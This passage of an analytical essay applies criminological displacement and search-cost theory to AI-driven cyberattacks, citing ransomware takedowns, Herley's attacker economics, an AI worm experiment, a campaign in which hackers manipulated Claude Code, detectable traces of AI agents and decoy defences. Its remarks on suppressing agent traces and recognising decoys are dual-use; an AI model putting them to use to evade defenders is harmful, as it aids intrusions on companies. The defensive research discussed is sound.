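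Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand money. At LockBit, the most prominent of them in 2023, a core team supplied the software and handled negotiations and payments, while freelance hackers known as affiliates broke into companies for a share of the ransom. In February 2024, police took over LockBit's website and exposed the identities of affiliates in Operation Cronos.

LockBit was back online within a week and tried to look unaffected. Trend Micro's *Pushing the Outer Limits* (2024) concluded that the group was inflating its figures. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* recounts that two major criminal forums had also banned LockBit's leader for his behaviour, so he had lost the obvious places to reassure his affiliates. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes further sanctions and arrests that autumn, including that of a suspected LockBit developer who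 had gone on holiday.

Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* reports that LockBit's affiliates moved to other ransomware programmes, as did those of ALPHV, a rival group that disappeared in March 2024 after apparently cheating its partners. The affiliates kept their skills and needed only a new supplier. Black Kite's *The LockBit and AlphV Aftermath* finds that affiliates' ties to groups have since become looser. Hackers once had to prove their skill before joining a leading group, and tended to stay loyal to it. Flare's *The Fall of LockBit and the Rise of 2025 Ransomware Chaos* (2025) reports that "low-effort" groups had filled much of the gap by July 2025.

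It is less clear whether the total number of attacks fell. An official involved in Operation Cronos told Computer Weekly that ransomware had been rising quickly before the operation and then levelled off. He partly credited other police operations and greater awareness among companies, and expected attacks to rise again if the police relaxed. Most of the other evidence comes from security companies that sell protection against ransomware, and none of it shows how many affiliates moved and how many quit. This evidence gives good reason to think that LockBit lost its position, but we can learn little from it about how much crime that prevented.

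### Trust, reputation and the work of rebuilding

Rebuilding a service took little time. In December 2022, half of the booters that returned on newly registered domains were working within eight hours of registering them. In May 2023, half were working within two hours. Running a criminal service over the long term may be tedious, but the work of restoring one cannot explain why 80 to 90 percent of the visits disappeared, or why the owners could not win their customers back.

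Reputation explains more, at least for people who sell to strangers. Bhaskar and colleagues found that sellers who received bad ratings then lost sales and were more likely to leave the market. A good record is worth money, so a seller who can take it to another market has good reason to move quickly. Most of the identifiable sellers from AlphaBay did that. A seller who has to abandon his name starts again with no customers, even if he has the same drugs and the same skill in mailing them.

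Whether a seller has to abandon his old name depends on trust. After an ordinary closure, he mainly worries about where to find his customers. After Hansa, his old name was evidence against him, and he also had to worry that police had read his messages and might control the next market too. LockBit's affiliates were in a similar position after police published their identities, and they had reason to doubt both the group's security and its leader. The comparison between AlphaBay and Hansa is the best evidence that lost trust slows displacement, though Hansa's small size makes that evidence weaker than it first appears.

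British police tried to create the same distrust among booter customers by setting up fake booters. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive soon afterwards. Fear of arrest became more common in discussions on HackForums, where people had once treated booters as practically legal. But this did not keep the number of attacks down, perhaps because a customer who risks little more than $20 needs to trust his supplier much less than a drug dealer needs to trust a market.

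None of these limits did lasting damage to a whole trade. Particular booters, sellers and brands lost business, and others took it over. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would call much of this "replacement", because the new booter owners and drug dealers may be different people from the old ones.

### How far weaker limits raised displacement

After shutdowns, online criminal trades as a whole recovered quickly and almost completely. Attacks for hire recovered in 3 to 13 weeks, and drug sales passed their old level in about two months. Studies of street crime usually find that displacement cancels only part of the reduction in crime. Weaker limits on displacement online may explain some of this difference, since card fraud moved online on a large scale after chips made cards harder to counterfeit, but they may not explain all of it.

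But the drug markets could have recovered without displacement. They were growing quickly before Operation Onymous, and would have kept growing even if no dealer had changed markets. To separate growth from displacement, researchers would need an equivalent of the control area in the street studies, but an operation against a worldwide trade leaves no part unaffected. The evidence on individuals doesn't settle the question either, because it ranges from almost no traceable movement after Onymous to a good deal after AlphaBay, and much of that range comes from differences in the researchers' methods.

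Weaker limits on displacement seem to have helped criminal trades recover much faster, but to have had a smaller and more uneven effect on individual offenders. Committed offenders moved within days. Casual ones often stopped when their usual website disappeared, even though a replacement was a few clicks away and the police were unlikely to come after them.

### Why a takedown is not like a lock

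Takedowns remove a supplier or marketplace, whereas hardening makes a victim more difficult to attack. Suppose a gamer wants to knock a particular opponent offline. If police seize the booter he uses, he can switch to another. If the opponent protects his connection instead, the gamer can still attack other people, but he has no quarrel with them. For offenders like him, displacement after a takedown is probably greater than hardening would cause.

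When one company patches its software, a ransomware affiliate can extort another just as profitably. He keeps his name, tools and partners, and he doesn't have to persuade anyone to trust him. The need to rebuild trust, which seems to have limited displacement most after the operations against Hansa and LockBit, would not slow him at all.

The same applies to an AI attacker that finds its own targets and writes its own tools. It would depend on trust only when it had to buy from other criminals or sell to them, for example to dispose of stolen data. Police also publicized most of these takedowns as widely as they could, and some offenders quit because of what they read. But a company that patches a server usually tells nobody, so an attacker that fails there learns only that it can't get into that server.

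## Limited effort and the cost of searching

An attacker that fails to get into one server can look for another, try another way into the same one, or stop. Search cost is what it takes to find and examine one more possible target or method. For people, this is mostly effort. A burglar who finds new locks on his usual street has to walk other streets, watch houses and learn when their owners are out, and he may still come home with nothing.

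People often give up well before the effort becomes too much for them. For example, most of one large booter's PayPal customers gave up when they would have had to switch to Bitcoin. An AI system doesn't get tired or bored. Its search cost is mostly the cost of computing, so effort would limit displacement only to the extent that this cost does.

### The tedium of cybercrime

The booter owners who reopened within hours of a police seizure had months of dull work ahead of them. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), interviewed people who ran booters and studied forum posts about other criminal services. Most of the interviewees' time went on maintenance. They rented servers, replaced them when hosting companies threw them out, scanned the internet for badly configured machines and helped customers who could not get the service to work. One of them liked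 being able to smoke marijuana while he earned money. Others burned out, including an owner who lost all motivation after almost a year. Somebody in a chat channel wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". (A botnet is a network of hijacked computers.)

Support work in cybercrime often pays poorly, and some forum moderators earn about $20 a month. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a research summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, concludes that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the justice system. Boredom therefore seems to limit this support work more than the police do, though the evidence comes from interviews and forum posts, not from counting how many people left and why.

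Collier and colleagues found that most of the work stayed manual because the people doing it lacked the skill to automate it. AI could supply that skill. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in more than 3,000 threads from cybercrime forums, and later added a sample that ran to July 2026. They found that AI was used mainly for logistics and automation, such as running fake social media accounts and writing the opening emails of frauds, and saw little disruption of technical hacking. "Vibe coding", which means having an AI write a program from plain-language instructions, became common in 2026 but worked well mainly for people who could already program.

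Forum users don't represent all attackers. State hackers don't discuss their methods on forums, and a criminal who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that AI is so fashionable, and such a good selling point, that real successes would have left more traces. Their findings suggest that AI has begun to take over the tedious work in cybercrime while people still run the business.

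If AI did take over the whole business, an operator's boredom would matter much less. Unlike the booter reseller's forgotten program, an AI attacker whose operator had lost interest could keep finding victims until somebody stopped paying to run it.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Around 2011, two billion people used the internet, most of them carelessly. In one survey, 90 percent reused passwords across accounts. Security experts like to say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. If that were true of every user, almost everyone would have been robbed, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5 percent. Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain this gap in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*

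Their answer is that criminals who attack a crowd have to make money on average. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking *N* people is

$$U = (1-b)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that person *i* falls for the attack, *G<sub>i</sub>* is what the attacker gains if so, *b* is the probability that a bank or other company stops the fraud, and *C(N)* is the cost of attacking all *N* people. Many attacks would succeed against at least one person and still lose money overall.

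Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their banking password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent. The attack then opens one account per million people. If that account holds $100, the attacker profits only if researching each person costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Anyone else who tries the same trick gets into the same account, so if a hundred attackers share the $100, each can spend only a ten-thousandth of a cent per person.

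Cheap AI research would not make this attack profitable on its own. At one cent a person, researching a million people would cost $10,000. But if an AI attacker could work out everyone's username and dog's name, it would get into one account per hundred people, and without rivals it would make a profit at any cost below $1 a person. In this example, finding more information would help the attacker much more than lowering the cost of research.

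Attackers also ignore working methods when an easier one is available. Researchers found a way to use stolen European bank cards without knowing the PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it, since European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN protection. Attacks like this one may become worthwhile once the easier method is blocked, and crime could then shift to them.

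The argument covers strangers who attack ordinary internet users for money, not spies, personal enemies or anyone else who wants one particular victim, and its percentages are assumptions. But Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make a similar case about companies. Only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and Murphy and Stone think many companies without one assume, so far correctly, that attackers will not bother with them. In their view, vulnerable targets are plentiful, and the limits on attacks are a shortage of trained attackers and the expense of developing ways to break in. Part of their evidence is indirect, such as a ransomware group's records of vacancies for skilled staff. If they are right, a displaced attacker can move to one of many good targets that nobody is attacking.

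How far cost restrains an attacker depends on how it grows with the number of targets. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets costs far less than twice as much:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

Unlike spam, an attack that requires someone to study each victim doesn't scale. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) gives an example in which $2,800 pays for 350 million spam emails, but for only 386 targets if each takes an hour of work at the minimum wage. Most kinds of attack need some work on each target, so Herley considers cost the main limit on attackers.

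AI might remove that limit by doing the work on each target. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI agents to probe thousands of systems and tailor the attack to each at almost no additional cost. This is a position paper and does not measure that cost.

### A rule for when to stop looking

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how long someone should keep searching when each look costs money. His rule shows how search cost affects displacement. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of what real attackers earn.

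Suppose an attacker wants one target. It can examine as many as it likes, one at a time, and pays a search cost *c* to learn each one's value *x*. Let *z* be its expected net gain if it searches in the best possible way. After each look it can take the target, which is worth *x*, or carry on searching. Since there is no shortage of targets, carrying on is worth *z*, just as it was at the start. It should therefore take any target worth more than *z* and pass over the rest, so that

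$$z = E[\max(x, z)] - c$$

Subtracting *z* from both sides and rearranging gives Weitzman's rule for this case:

$$c = E[\max(x - z,\, 0)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected improvement on *z* from one more look. The attacker sets its standard where that improvement equals the cost of the look.

Suppose target values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, so most targets are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The rule becomes *z* = 1,000 × ln(1,000/*c*). One attacker pays $200 a look, perhaps because a person has to spend some hours on each target, and the other pays $2.

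| | $200 a look | $2 a look |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks | 5 | 500 |
| Average spending on search | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected net gain (*z*) | $1,609 | $6,215 |
| *z* after hardening makes half the targets worthless | $916 | $5,521 |

Both attackers spend $1,000, but the one with the cheap search is much choosier. Hardening costs each of them $693 (1,000 × ln 2; the figures in the table are rounded), which is 43 percent of the expected gain for the attacker with the more expensive search but only 11 percent for the one with the cheap search.

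Each attacker continues only if it expects more from searching than from giving up. If giving up is worth $1,000 to each, both attack at first. After the hardening, the first attacker can expect only $916 from searching, so it quits, while the second moves on to the next target. Defenders would need to make about 46 percent of all targets worthless to make the first attacker quit, and 99.5 percent to make the second quit.

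Human and AI attackers also differ in their real outside options. Murphy and Stone point out that well-paid software jobs reward many of the skills that hacking requires, so a good hacker in a country with a technology industry gives up a lot by staying a criminal. An AI attacker has no career to give up. Its operator could use the same computing power for something else, but may have no better use for it if an attack costs only a few dollars and is profitable.

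### Tails, small pools and shared defences

The exponential distribution was a convenient choice, and a different one changes the result. The next table compares it with two other distributions that have the same mean of $1,000. One spreads values evenly between zero and $2,000, so no target is worth more than twice the mean. The other, a Pareto distribution, has a fat tail. Its targets are all worth at least $500, and the share worth more than a given amount falls to a quarter each time that amount doubles, so a few are worth many times the mean.

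| Target values | *z* at $200 a look | After hardening | *z* at $2 a look | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | $1,106 | $735 | $1,911 | $1,874 |
| Exponential | $1,609 | $916 | $6,215 | $5,521 |
| Fat tail | $1,250 | $625 | $125,000 | $62,500 |

With an outside option of $1,000, an attacker that pays $200 to examine each target quits after the hardening in all three cases, while one that pays $2 continues in all three. How much it can gain by continuing varies enormously with how target values are distributed. When values are spread evenly, no target is worth more than $2,000, so an outside option worth that much would stop even an attacker that searches for free. When the distribution has a fat tail, cheap search is worth a great deal, but the $2 attacker must examine an average of 62,500 targets, at a cost of $125,000, to find one that meets its standard.

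Searching with little effort also helps an attacker less when valuable targets are easy to recognise. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them. A company's revenue is often public, so a ransomware group hardly needs AI to find rich companies, though it may need AI to find which of them left an old server connected to the internet.

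A small pool of targets limits every attacker. If there are only ten targets, with exponentially distributed values as before, the best is worth $2,929 on average. The attacker that pays $2 per search can examine all ten for $20, so cheaper search could save it at most $20.

Shared defences can be more effective still. The hardening considered so far ruins some targets but leaves the others as valuable as before, so a patient attacker can still find a good one. Suppose instead that banks recovered nine-tenths of every stolen sum, which would reduce the average value of a target to $100. An attacker who pays $200 to examine each target would never start. One who pays $2 could expect $391, which is less than its outside option, so it would quit too. Making nine-tenths of the targets worthless would lower the average value by the same amount, but the $2 attacker could still expect $3,912 and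 would continue.

This is a strong argument for defences that reduce the value of all targets, such as fraud detection at banks. Florêncio and Herley reach a similar conclusion from their formula, in which the probability that a bank stops the fraud applies to every victim, careful or careless. When many companies use the same software, a patch that all of them install can end an attack everywhere, but until they install it, an attacker that has found one way in can use it on all of them.

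### How far search costs have fallen

The cost to real attackers may be far from $2 a look. One useful case is the hacking campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group working for the Chinese state. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into automating 80 to 90 percent of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

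People still did some of the work, so this was not fully an AI attacker, and their share limits the saving. If they did 10 to 20 percent of the labour and the rest cost nothing, a $200 look would have cost $20 to $40. In the exponential example, that would be enough for displacement even without complete automation. An attacker who pays $40 a look can expect $3,219, or $2,526 after hardening makes half the targets worthless, and both are well above the outside option of $1,000.

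But 30 targets is a small number for an attacker whose searches are supposed to take little effort. The hackers may have been short of people for the remaining work, or they may have wanted only those 30 organisations' secrets. Spies are a poor test of how widely a thief would search, because a thief can take anyone's money.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the effects of AI on crime more broadly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. To estimate how AI would change these numbers, they used nine human experts for one model and language models simulating experts for the other eight.

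In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor was responsible across the models. AI contributed both to "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and to "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, richer or better defended victims. One would expect both if searching had come to take less effort, since an attacker could then examine more targets and be choosier about them.

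The estimates are weakest for quantities, such as the number of attempts, which matter most for displacement. The human experts disagreed much more about these than about probabilities of success, and the language models often gave lower figures for them than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models also estimate total damage, so they can't show whether an additional attack came from an attacker who moved on from a hardened target or from one who would have attacked anyway.

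The price of using AI is falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a search that cost $200 in computing would cost $2 in less than two years. The estimate is based on benchmark questions rather than break-ins, and an attacker who always uses the newest and most expensive model will save less. Even so, if AI systems can do most of the searching, the price of computing is unlikely to limit them for long.

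### Failures, false positives and budgets

Cheap attempts often fail. Zhuo and colleagues list the best results on several hacking tests in early 2026, including success rates of 55 percent on CyBench, 12.5 percent on CVE-bench and 0.2 percent on SeCodePLT. Models have improved since then, so current failure rates are probably lower. A 12.5 percent success rate on usable targets would not change the outcome in the exponential example. The $2 attacker's expected gain would fall from $6,215 to $4,135, still four times its outside option. At 0.2 percent, it would expect to gain nothing and would quit.

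Failure matters more when each attempt is expensive, and this is the subject of Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He studies false positives, which for an attacker are targets that take effort and yield nothing. Suppose an attempt costs *C*, a success brings a net gain of *G*, and a fraction *d* of all people would prove profitable. Attacking everyone pays only if

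$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If an attempt costs $20 and a success brings $2,000, about one person in a hundred has to be a profitable victim. At 20 cents an attempt, one in ten thousand is enough.

An attacker that can't attack everyone has to guess which targets are worth attacking. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack brings in nine times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker can tell a profitable target from an unprofitable one nine times out of ten. If one person in ten is profitable, the attacker's best strategy reaches 82 percent of the profitable targets. If only one in a hundred is profitable, it reaches 34 percent, because looking for the rest would waste too much effort. A tenfold fall in the number of profitable targets therefore produces a 24-fold fall in the number who become victims.

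Careful people make the search so unrewarding that careless people escape as well, much as burglary on the British housing estate fell even in homes that still had coin meters. This diffusion of benefits depends on the cost of false positives. If each attempt in Herley's example were a hundred times cheaper, the attacker could profit from attacking everyone, even when only one person in a hundred is a potential victim, and careless people would lose their protection.

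Herley uses the same reasoning to explain why many fraudsters who promise a share of a fortune by email say they are in Nigeria, although the country is widely associated with this kind of fraud. In one collection of such emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes a lot of work. An absurd story puts off people who would become suspicious later, so the fraudster can spend his time on the most gullible.

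Herley's explanation may be wrong. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails sent but had no data on which ones worked. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails, with little success, because the format is easy to copy. AI offers a rough test. If Herley is right, fraudsters who let software answer the replies no longer need to put off sceptics, so their stories should become more believable. Hughes and colleagues found criminals using AI for fraud emails, but did not examine whether their stories had become more believable.

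Rare victims remain a problem even for an attacker that can search with little effort, because it has to learn how to recognize them. In Herley's example, a clue makes a target 90 percent likely to be profitable when one person in a hundred is. When only one in 100,000 is, the same clue leaves less than a one in a thousand chance. Finding a better clue would require many examples of profitable victims, which the attacker lacks. Criminals rarely share such data with competitors. An operator who runs many copies of an AI attacker could at least pool what they learn, though all the copies would start without those examples.

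An attacker's budget can also run out. Herley imagines an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 an attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. This attacker has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts and yields about 50 victims. But if the attacker used the cheaper attempts to look for victims who are one in a million, it would have about a 95 percent chance of finding none. It then couldn't tell whether it had been unlucky or had misjudged the opportunity. An AI worm that spread on stolen computers would avoid much of this cost, but other AI attackers need someone willing to keep paying through a long run of failures.

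### When search is almost free

Weitzman's attacker wants only one target, whereas software can attack many. Herley observes that if an attack cost nothing, criminals would use it on everyone all the time and exhaust every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared. Such an attacker would cause enormous harm but would not be displaced to other targets, because it would already be attacking them.

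Suppose 60 companies are vulnerable and worth attacking. A ransomware group has enough people to extort ten of them a year. If five of those ten install better defences, the group can attack five of the other 50, and the total stays at ten. An AI attacker with unlimited capacity would attack all 60. If five of them installed better defences, it would attack the remaining 55, which are no worse off because it would have attacked them anyway.

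Displacement would therefore be greatest for an attacker that can find targets with little effort but exploit only some of them. Ransomware could fit this description if AI found the victims while people still handled the negotiations. Theft from bank accounts could fit it too. According to Herley, stealing passwords is easy, and the scarce resource is "money mules", people who pass stolen money on, because each can be used for only one or two transfers. Automating the search would give a gang with ten mules more accounts to choose from, so it could switch to another account if a bank protected one.

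## Familiarity with places and targets

An attacker that can examine a thousand targets for a few dollars still has to know that they exist and understand each one well enough to get in. People pick up most of this knowledge in daily life, and the criminologists Patricia and Paul Brantingham built crime pattern theory on that observation. They argue that offenders have routines like everyone else, so their crimes cluster where there are suitable targets within their awareness space, the places they know from those routines.

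The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing includes in this space former homes, former workplaces, and the streets where friends and relatives live. The space can also include "crime attractors", places such as shopping malls and drug markets that offenders visit because they know about the opportunities there. When police suppress crime at an attractor, the Center considers displacement to the surrounding streets particularly likely, since offenders know those streets too.

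Displacement becomes less likely with distance, a pattern the criminologist John Eck called familiarity decay. A river or another barrier can stop it sooner. The Brantinghams argued that police could therefore predict where crime would move, but the Center notes that the police would need detailed knowledge of the opportunities for crime in the area.

Offenders can also be unfamiliar with nearby places. If police stop a shop from selling alcohol to minors, the Center doubts that its young customers will go to another shop. Most shops refuse to serve them, and they may not know which ones don't. Somebody who could ask every shop in the city would soon find out.

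### What keeps offenders close to home

Studies of the journey to crime, which measure how far offenders travel from home, usually find that most trips are short, often no more than a mile or two. The data come from offenders whom police have caught, and those who travel further may be harder to catch. Offenders may stay near home because the trip is shorter or because they know the area. An AI attacker does not have to travel, so only the second explanation could apply to it.

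The Dutch criminologist Wim Bernasco found a way to separate the two in *A Sentimental Journey to Crime* (2010), which examined where offenders used to live. They were more likely to offend in their former neighbourhoods than in similar ones where they had never lived, especially if they had stayed a long time and moved away recently. A former home can be on the other side of the city, so the wish to save a journey doesn't explain this. (Old friends might, if they give the offender a reason to visit.)

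Burglars' own accounts also suggest that knowledge of the target matters. Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis for *Burglars on the Job* (1994). Most had a house in mind before they set out. They knew the occupants, had a tip from someone who did, or had watched the place themselves.

Familiarity gives such a burglar three kinds of knowledge. He knows that the house exists. He knows how it works, including the weak back door, the hours when the owners are out and the quickest way off the street. He also knows what is normal there, so he can spot an unfamiliar parked car and avoid drawing the neighbours' attention. An AI attacker starts with none of this local knowledge, and how easily it can make up for the lack depends on the kind.

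### Finding out that a target exists

Finding potential targets on the internet was easy before AI. One computer running ZMap, a tool University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, can check nearly every ordinary internet address for a particular service in under 45 minutes.

AI adds the ability to act on what a scan finds. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The attacker wrote the scanning instructions in advance, but the agents dealt with technical problems and changed their internet addresses without help.

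The limit that keeps a burglar from robbing an unfamiliar street hardly applies to an attacker that can list every network address. Some targets are still hidden, such as a computer that isn't connected to a network, and a scan doesn't reveal whether a machine holds payroll records or holiday photographs.

### Learning how a target works

AI attackers can often work out an unfamiliar system by probing it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of decoys in which AI agents first attacked web applications that had no special defence. The agents were given an address and a list of acceptable goals, such as reading a secret file, but were not told what the application was, what was wrong with it or how to log in. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, broke into 26 of 40 applications. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies used in real intrusions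 in 2026, broke into 20 of the same 40 and 15 of another 20, with about 20 minutes for each. All the flaws were public by 2024, so the models may have read about them in training.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested learning on a larger scale. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods and can enter only machines with the matching flaws. Theirs used an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reached. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network.

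Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read published information about these flaws during the run, and 41 of its 67 attempts on the machines succeeded. An attacker like this doesn't need earlier experience of a flaw if somebody has described it in enough detail.

But Guan and colleagues made the network easy to attack. They gave every machine at least one flaw, installed no antivirus or active firewall, and let each machine connect to all the others. On a well-maintained network, many machines would have had no flaw to exploit, and people might have been watching for the worm. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines. The experiment is good evidence that AI can learn to break into unfamiliar machines, but weak evidence of how far a worm would spread through a real company's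 network. It also doesn't measure displacement, since nobody repaired a machine during a run to see where the worm would go instead.

The worm's failures resemble familiarity decay, except that a target was distant if little had been written about attacking similar ones. The worm did best against common Linux services, which feature prominently in public material on hacking. It did worse with web applications whose structure it had to guess, and sometimes spent time on pages that didn't exist. It also struggled with Windows command lines and with machines that required a password stored elsewhere on the network.

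If that is typical, an AI attacker that loses one target would be most likely to succeed against others with similar software, wherever they are. Researchers would need to look for displacement among those targets, as they look for it in the streets around a police operation. But the pattern may fade, because the worm used a fairly small model from 2025, and Guan and colleagues expect better models to close much of the gap.

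Real intrusions also rely on published knowledge. In September 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a break-in in which AI agents carried out every step. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* that the agents used only known flaws and finished in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that people would have needed about two weeks. The attacker left behind an 80-page report on the victim's security. Even if parts of it were wrong, the agents had apparently learned a great deal in that time about a network they had never seen.

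### Knowing what is normal

Much of what an insider knows is not written down. A clerk may know that the finance director never approves payments by email, or that nobody uses a certain server except on Sundays. She may recognise a supplier's voice on the phone. She also knows which backup disk is locked in a cupboard, where no program can reach it. An AI attacker can't learn these things by scanning from outside, and it has no contact inside to tell it about them.

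Once inside, an AI attacker can read emails and logs to reconstruct some of these habits. But it has to explore first, which regular users don't need to do. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload page that did not exist, where a regular user might have stopped after two.

Reports of real intrusions describe other conspicuous behaviour. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report for Unit 42 that AI agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 in which attackers got into a web application and then handed over to an AI agent. The agents left section headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts. One ran about 800 different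 commands in 140 minutes, roughly one every ten seconds, whereas the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was at the keyboard.

Some of this noise comes from design choices. Otto reported that the tools Google examined gave up stealth for speed and still succeeded. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out concealment, so other AI worms might not show the recognisable patterns in their worm's activity. An operator could tell an agent to work slowly and delete its notes.

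Other habits are harder to suppress. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that required attackers to write something before getting what they wanted. One required a description of a proposed software change before it released any credentials. The researchers used such answers, along with what the agents called themselves, to identify which of 15 AI models each agent was using, and were right about 90 percent of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify the model.

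That test distinguishes between models, which is easier than distinguishing an intruder from the staff. If a company's employees write their change records with the same model the intruder uses, the intruder's prose will look normal. Ordinary use of AI at work could therefore give an AI attacker some of the cover that a burglar has on his own street.

Conspicuous behaviour also helps defenders only if somebody notices it in time. Even then, the attacker loses one target and can try the next, unless the defenders pass on what they saw. Unfamiliarity gives a burglar a reason to stay out of a new neighbourhood, but for an AI attacker it mainly lowers the chance of success at each new target, which matters less when each attempt takes little effort.

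### Decoys

Defenders can exploit an intruder's ignorance of what is normal by adding things that no legitimate user would touch, such as a fake login page or a password that opens nothing. Anyone who uses them is probably an intruder. Roh and colleagues had an AI model read each application's source code and plan decoys for it. When a visitor touched a decoy, or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, the system sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

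| Attacker | Applications | Break-ins without decoys | Break-ins with decoys | Break-ins on the copy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | Same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 others | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 applications in the middle row had no valid run with decoys, so the zero in that row is based on 31 applications. The system usually identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. It never misidentified the automated visitor that stood in for ordinary users, but that visitor only followed links and did not log in or upload anything.

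ARTEX's attacks often succeeded, but against a decoy copy instead of the real machine. For displacement, this may be the main advantage of a decoy over a lock, because an attacker stopped by a lock knows it has failed and might as well go elsewhere, while one that has broken into the copy has no obvious reason to leave. The runs don't show whether it would move on after discovering that what it took was worthless, because each offered only one application.

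Across 120 tasks with decoys, some of which used a second version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In five of those reports, it correctly identified something else as a decoy. It became suspicious mainly when it checked for consistency, for example when a page returned the same secret whatever request it sent. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so some attackers are much easier to fool than others. Both had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

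In the experiment, Roh and colleagues' system could always identify the attacker's requests, but it would treat an attacker that changed its identity as a new visitor. The agents SiliconANGLE described were already changing their internet addresses automatically. The experiment also did not compare the defence with simply blocking suspicious visitors, which might have protected the real applications equally well.

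Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared decoys with ordinary hardening and found that the decoys prevented no additional thefts. In his first trials, an agent ignored every decoy because it could reach a page that leaked a real key, and it stole the protected records in six requests. He then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 under each of three conditions. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 40 with the leak closed, whether or not a fake key replaced the real one. However, the fake key let the system detect the intruder and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions.

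In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, chose it instead and was cut off as an intruder. A human employee would have had little reason to look for another key. As companies give more work to AI agents, accessing a decoy will become weaker evidence of an attack.

AgentTrap, another decoy system, also left the real weakness within reach. Roh and colleagues reported in 2026 that it reduced the share of successful attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. Decoys seem to work best when the attacker can't avoid them, or when touching one blocks the way to the real target. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky were more hopeful about decoys as lures in 2025, when they proposed traps that exploit AI agents' biases and limited memory.

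Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an AI agent given a list of clues that reveal well-known decoy systems. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified them correctly in 97 percent of cases with the clues and 19 percent without them. Those decoys were open-source programs, so anyone could study how they behave. A private decoy that a company builds around its own application is harder to learn about in advance, much like the clerk's knowledge of who approves payments.

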